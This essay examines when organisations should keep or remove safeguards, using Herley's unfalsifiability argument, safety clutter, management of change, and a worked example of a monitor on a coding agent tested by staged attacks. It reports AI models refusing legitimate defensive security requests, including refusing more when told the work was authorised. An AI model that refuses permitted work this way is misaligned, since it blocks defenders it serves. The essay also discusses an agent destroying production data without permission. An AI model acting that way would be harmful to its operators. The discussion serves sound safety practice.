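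As well as giving up too much protection, organisations make the mistake of keeping safeguards that do nothing. *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) explains why these are so hard to remove.

Suppose an expert says that a measure is necessary for security, meaning that every system that will never suffer a certain harm has that measure. To refute this, a critic would have to find a system that lacks the measure and will never suffer the harm. A break-in proves that a system is vulnerable, but nobody can ever establish that a system will stay safe, because a break-in may still come after a quiet year. Herley himself had used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online shop for fifteen years without trouble, and even that doesn't prove that a longer one is unnecessary.

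A new attack can justify adding a safeguard, but no observation can justify removing one, so any useless safeguards that people add by mistake accumulate.

The weaker claim that X *improves* security can be just as hard to refute. If people with and without the measure come to harm equally often, its defenders can reply that it is a backup, that attackers are using an easier route for now, or that the attack is too rare to show up in the data. Herley's example of a backup is a lifeboat, which makes no difference to a voyage unless the ship sinks. All three replies are good reasons not to remove the coding company's monitor just because its log is empty, but people could use them equally well to defend a useless monitor.

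Herley's main example of the result is password advice. Experts told people to make passwords long and complicated, change them regularly, and never write them down or reuse them. He found no organisation that supported these rules with evidence of better outcomes. Even one rule can be impossible to follow. Someone with 100 accounts and a different random password of moderate strength for each would have to remember the equivalent of the first 1,362 digits of pi. In the IEEE interview *Cormac Herley Rethinks How We Measure Cybercrime’s Impact and Cybersecurity’s Effectiveness* (2017), he says it took decades to discover that much of the advice was wrong.

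The discovery did come eventually, so people can reject a measure without the kind of proof that Herley shows is impossible. A company can justify removing its monitor if it estimates, from staged attacks and a range of probabilities, that the monitor prevents less loss than it costs. It doesn't have to prove that it will never need the monitor. Herley's argument is most damaging to people who say a system is insecure without a measure but won't say when the measure should make a difference.

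Industrial safety has the same problem. In 2018 Rae, Provan and colleagues introduced the term "safety clutter" for procedures, documents and activities that are meant to improve safety but don't make the work itself safer. It builds up when organisations duplicate checks, apply a rule for dangerous jobs to harmless ones, or specify a task in more detail than it needs. The phishing training that lowered employees' failure rate by only 1.7 percentage points may be an example, depending on what it cost.

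Rasmussen expects protections to decay, while Herley expects them to accumulate. Both can happen in the same company, because the outcome depends on who bears the burden of a safeguard and who gets blamed if something goes wrong without it. A security department that writes password rules doesn't spend its own time following them, but people will blame it for a break-in, so it has good reason to add rules and little reason to drop any. A team developing a self-driving car has to deal with every false alarm from the braking system, so it has a strong reason to suppress those alarms. An organisation can therefore fill in more safety forms every year while its most effective protections get weaker.

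### When safeguards block the defenders

Useless safeguards waste money and attention, and overcautious ones can help attackers by blocking the people who defend computer networks. Defenders have to study malicious software and look for weaknesses, so their questions to an AI model often resemble an attacker's.

Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, describes a study by the AI company Scale of 2,390 requests from a competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. All the requests came from defenders, and models refused 12.2% of them. The rates varied greatly by task:

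| Task | Share refused |
|---|---|
| Making a system harder to attack | 43.8% |
| Analysing malicious software | 34.3% |
| Looking for weaknesses | 22.7% |
| Responding to an incident | 18.9% |
| Reading logs | 0% |

Requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" were 2.72 times as likely to be refused. Explaining that the work was authorised also made refusal more likely. When the researchers retried refused requests, the refusal rate was 21.8% with such explanations left in and 13.7% with them removed.

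A model has good reason to distrust these explanations, because an attacker can type the same words, but they shouldn't make it refuse *more* often. Campbell recommends that the surrounding system verify who is authorised, so the model doesn't have to judge from the text.

According to Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, the main AI model that Hugging Face used refused to help investigate the July 2026 break-in. Hugging Face had to switch to a model it could run itself, which delayed its response. Cisco Talos argues that many companies could not have switched so quickly, and advises them to track how often their models refuse legitimate security work.

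Estimates of how much a safeguard harms legitimate users should therefore include attacks that defenders stop too late because of it. These delays could make a safeguard harmful overall even if it stops some attackers. Campbell's figures cover only defenders, so they can't establish whether this has happened. A developer that wants to loosen its filter also needs to know how many attackers the same refusals stop, and how many of those attackers would use another model instead.

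### Agreeing in advance on when to remove a safeguard

The coding company can guard against both mistakes by writing down, before it installs the monitor, what would justify keeping or removing it. Its record might look like this, assuming a 5% yearly chance of an attempt:

| Item | Entry for the monitor |
|---|---|
| Demand | The agent tries to destroy production data without permission |
| Expected result | The monitor stops at least 80 of 100 staged attempts that would otherwise succeed |
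| Grounds for removal | It stops fewer than 28 of them, or other safeguards now prevent most of the loss |
| Next review | In six months, or when the company changes the agent's underlying model |
| Backups to include in tests | Restricted deletion rights and offline copies |
| Cheaper version | No review of low-scoring alarms |
| Who decides | A manager who answers for both the monitor's costs and any losses |

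The first three entries follow Herley's remedy of stating the conditions under which a measure should make an observable difference. If it makes none under those conditions, the claim that it helps is wrong. The engineer can't use an empty log as grounds for removing the monitor, because the record specifies a different test, and the monitor's owner can't dismiss a bad result by saying that the real danger was always something else. If the monitor stops between 28 and 80 attempts, it is still worth its cost, but it isn't working properly and the company should try to repair it.

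The figure of 28 comes from the break-even formula, so the company has to recalculate it if the probability, the possible loss or the cost changes. For disasters too large for the budget, the company's minimum requirement applies instead.

Removing a safeguard should require the same kind of evidence as adding one. Suppose the company runs 60 staged attacks with the monitor and the same 60 without it, and no extra attacks succeed when the monitor is removed. By the rule of three, the monitor probably stops fewer than 5% of such attacks. If the chance of an attempt is 5% a year, the monitor prevents at most about $12,500 of expected losses, far less than its $70,000 cost, so the company has good reason to remove it. If the chance were 30%, the limit would be $75,000, which is more than the monitor costs, and the company would need to run more staged attacks to be sure.

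In this way, an observation can justify removing a measure despite Herley's argument. But the result applies only to attacks like the staged ones, and only while the other safeguards work. The company should therefore repeat the test with each backup switched off before concluding that it doesn't need the monitor.

A review date prevents the company from keeping a safeguard out of habit, but only if somebody decides what happens when the date passes without a review. A safeguard that switches off by default can be lost because staff were too busy to review it, while one that stays on by default may never be removed. The better default depends on which mistake is worse. Keeping a useless monitor costs the company $5,800 a month, while going without a useful one costs it about $10,800 a month on average, after subtracting the savings. The monitor should therefore stay on until somebody runs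 the test, and a missed review should go to a more senior manager. For a filter that blocks almost half of defenders' requests to secure their systems, the better default might be to loosen it.

When staff temporarily switch off a safeguard for a test or a repair, it should switch back on automatically at a set time unless someone renews the exception. Anthropic's classifiers did not run on its contractors' conversations for almost a year, and such a time limit could have shortened that gap.

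Uber relied on a human operator when it held back the brakes, but it also reduced the number of operators. Either decision might have looked acceptable if the other protection had stayed strong. In a large company, different teams may make such decisions without knowing about each other's, as the ferry's managers did. With a shared list of which safeguards rely on which others, a team that wants to remove one could see whom to ask first.

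Organisations can usually make a safeguard less burdensome without abolishing it. The coding company, for example, can stop reviewing low-scoring alarms and keep most of the monitor's protection. Uber might have reduced false alarms by letting the software brake gently while it checked the hazard. If such a change removes most of the burden, the pressure to abolish the safeguard should also fall.

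An engineer with a deadline gains from removing a monitor, and a security specialist whose job is to run it gains from keeping it. Both should provide evidence, but someone else should make the decision. An outsider may know too little about the system, which is one reason to agree on the test beforehand. The outsider then mostly has to compare the result with what was agreed. It also helps if the person who decides has to explain both an incident after a removal and the harm done by keeping a safeguard too long.

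### What chemical plants have to do

The process industry, which includes chemical plants and refineries, already has rules for part of this. In 1974, workers at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, removed a cracked reactor and connected the reactors on either side of it with a temporary pipe. Nobody had properly designed or tested the pipe for the job. It failed, and the explosion killed 28 people.

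Many countries now require a procedure called management of change. Under US rules from 1992, a plant that handles large amounts of dangerous chemicals must consider certain questions in writing before it changes its equipment, technology or procedures. These questions include the technical reason for the change, its effect on safety, how long it will last and who has to authorise it. The plant must also tell the affected workers and train them before it starts up the changed process. Replacing a part with one that meets the same specification is exempt.

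An AI company could adopt most of this procedure, but it would have to be careful about exempting a new version of a model as a replacement part. In the earlier tests of guardrails, the same filter was almost useless with one model and very valuable with another. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI concluded that there is no such thing as a "small" launch. Full reviews of every change would be impractical for a company that changes its software many times a day, and would soon become clutter themselves. The company could reserve them for changes to a safeguard, the model it protects or an agent's permissions, and run a short automatic set of staged attacks after every other change.

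Management of change begins when somebody proposes a change, so it gives nobody a reason to question a useless measure that has been in place for years. US plants must also update their hazard analysis at least every five years, but mainly to check that the protections are adequate, not to find unnecessary ones. The company's review dates would fill this gap.

The procedure can also miss a decline that nobody decided on. Uber's managers, for example, left the operators' videos unwatched without having to propose a change. To catch such declines, a company can treat a poor test result as if it were a proposed change. If its staff stopped nine of ten planted attacks in time last spring but only five this autumn, somebody should have to explain what changed and either repair the safeguard or formally accept the greater risk.
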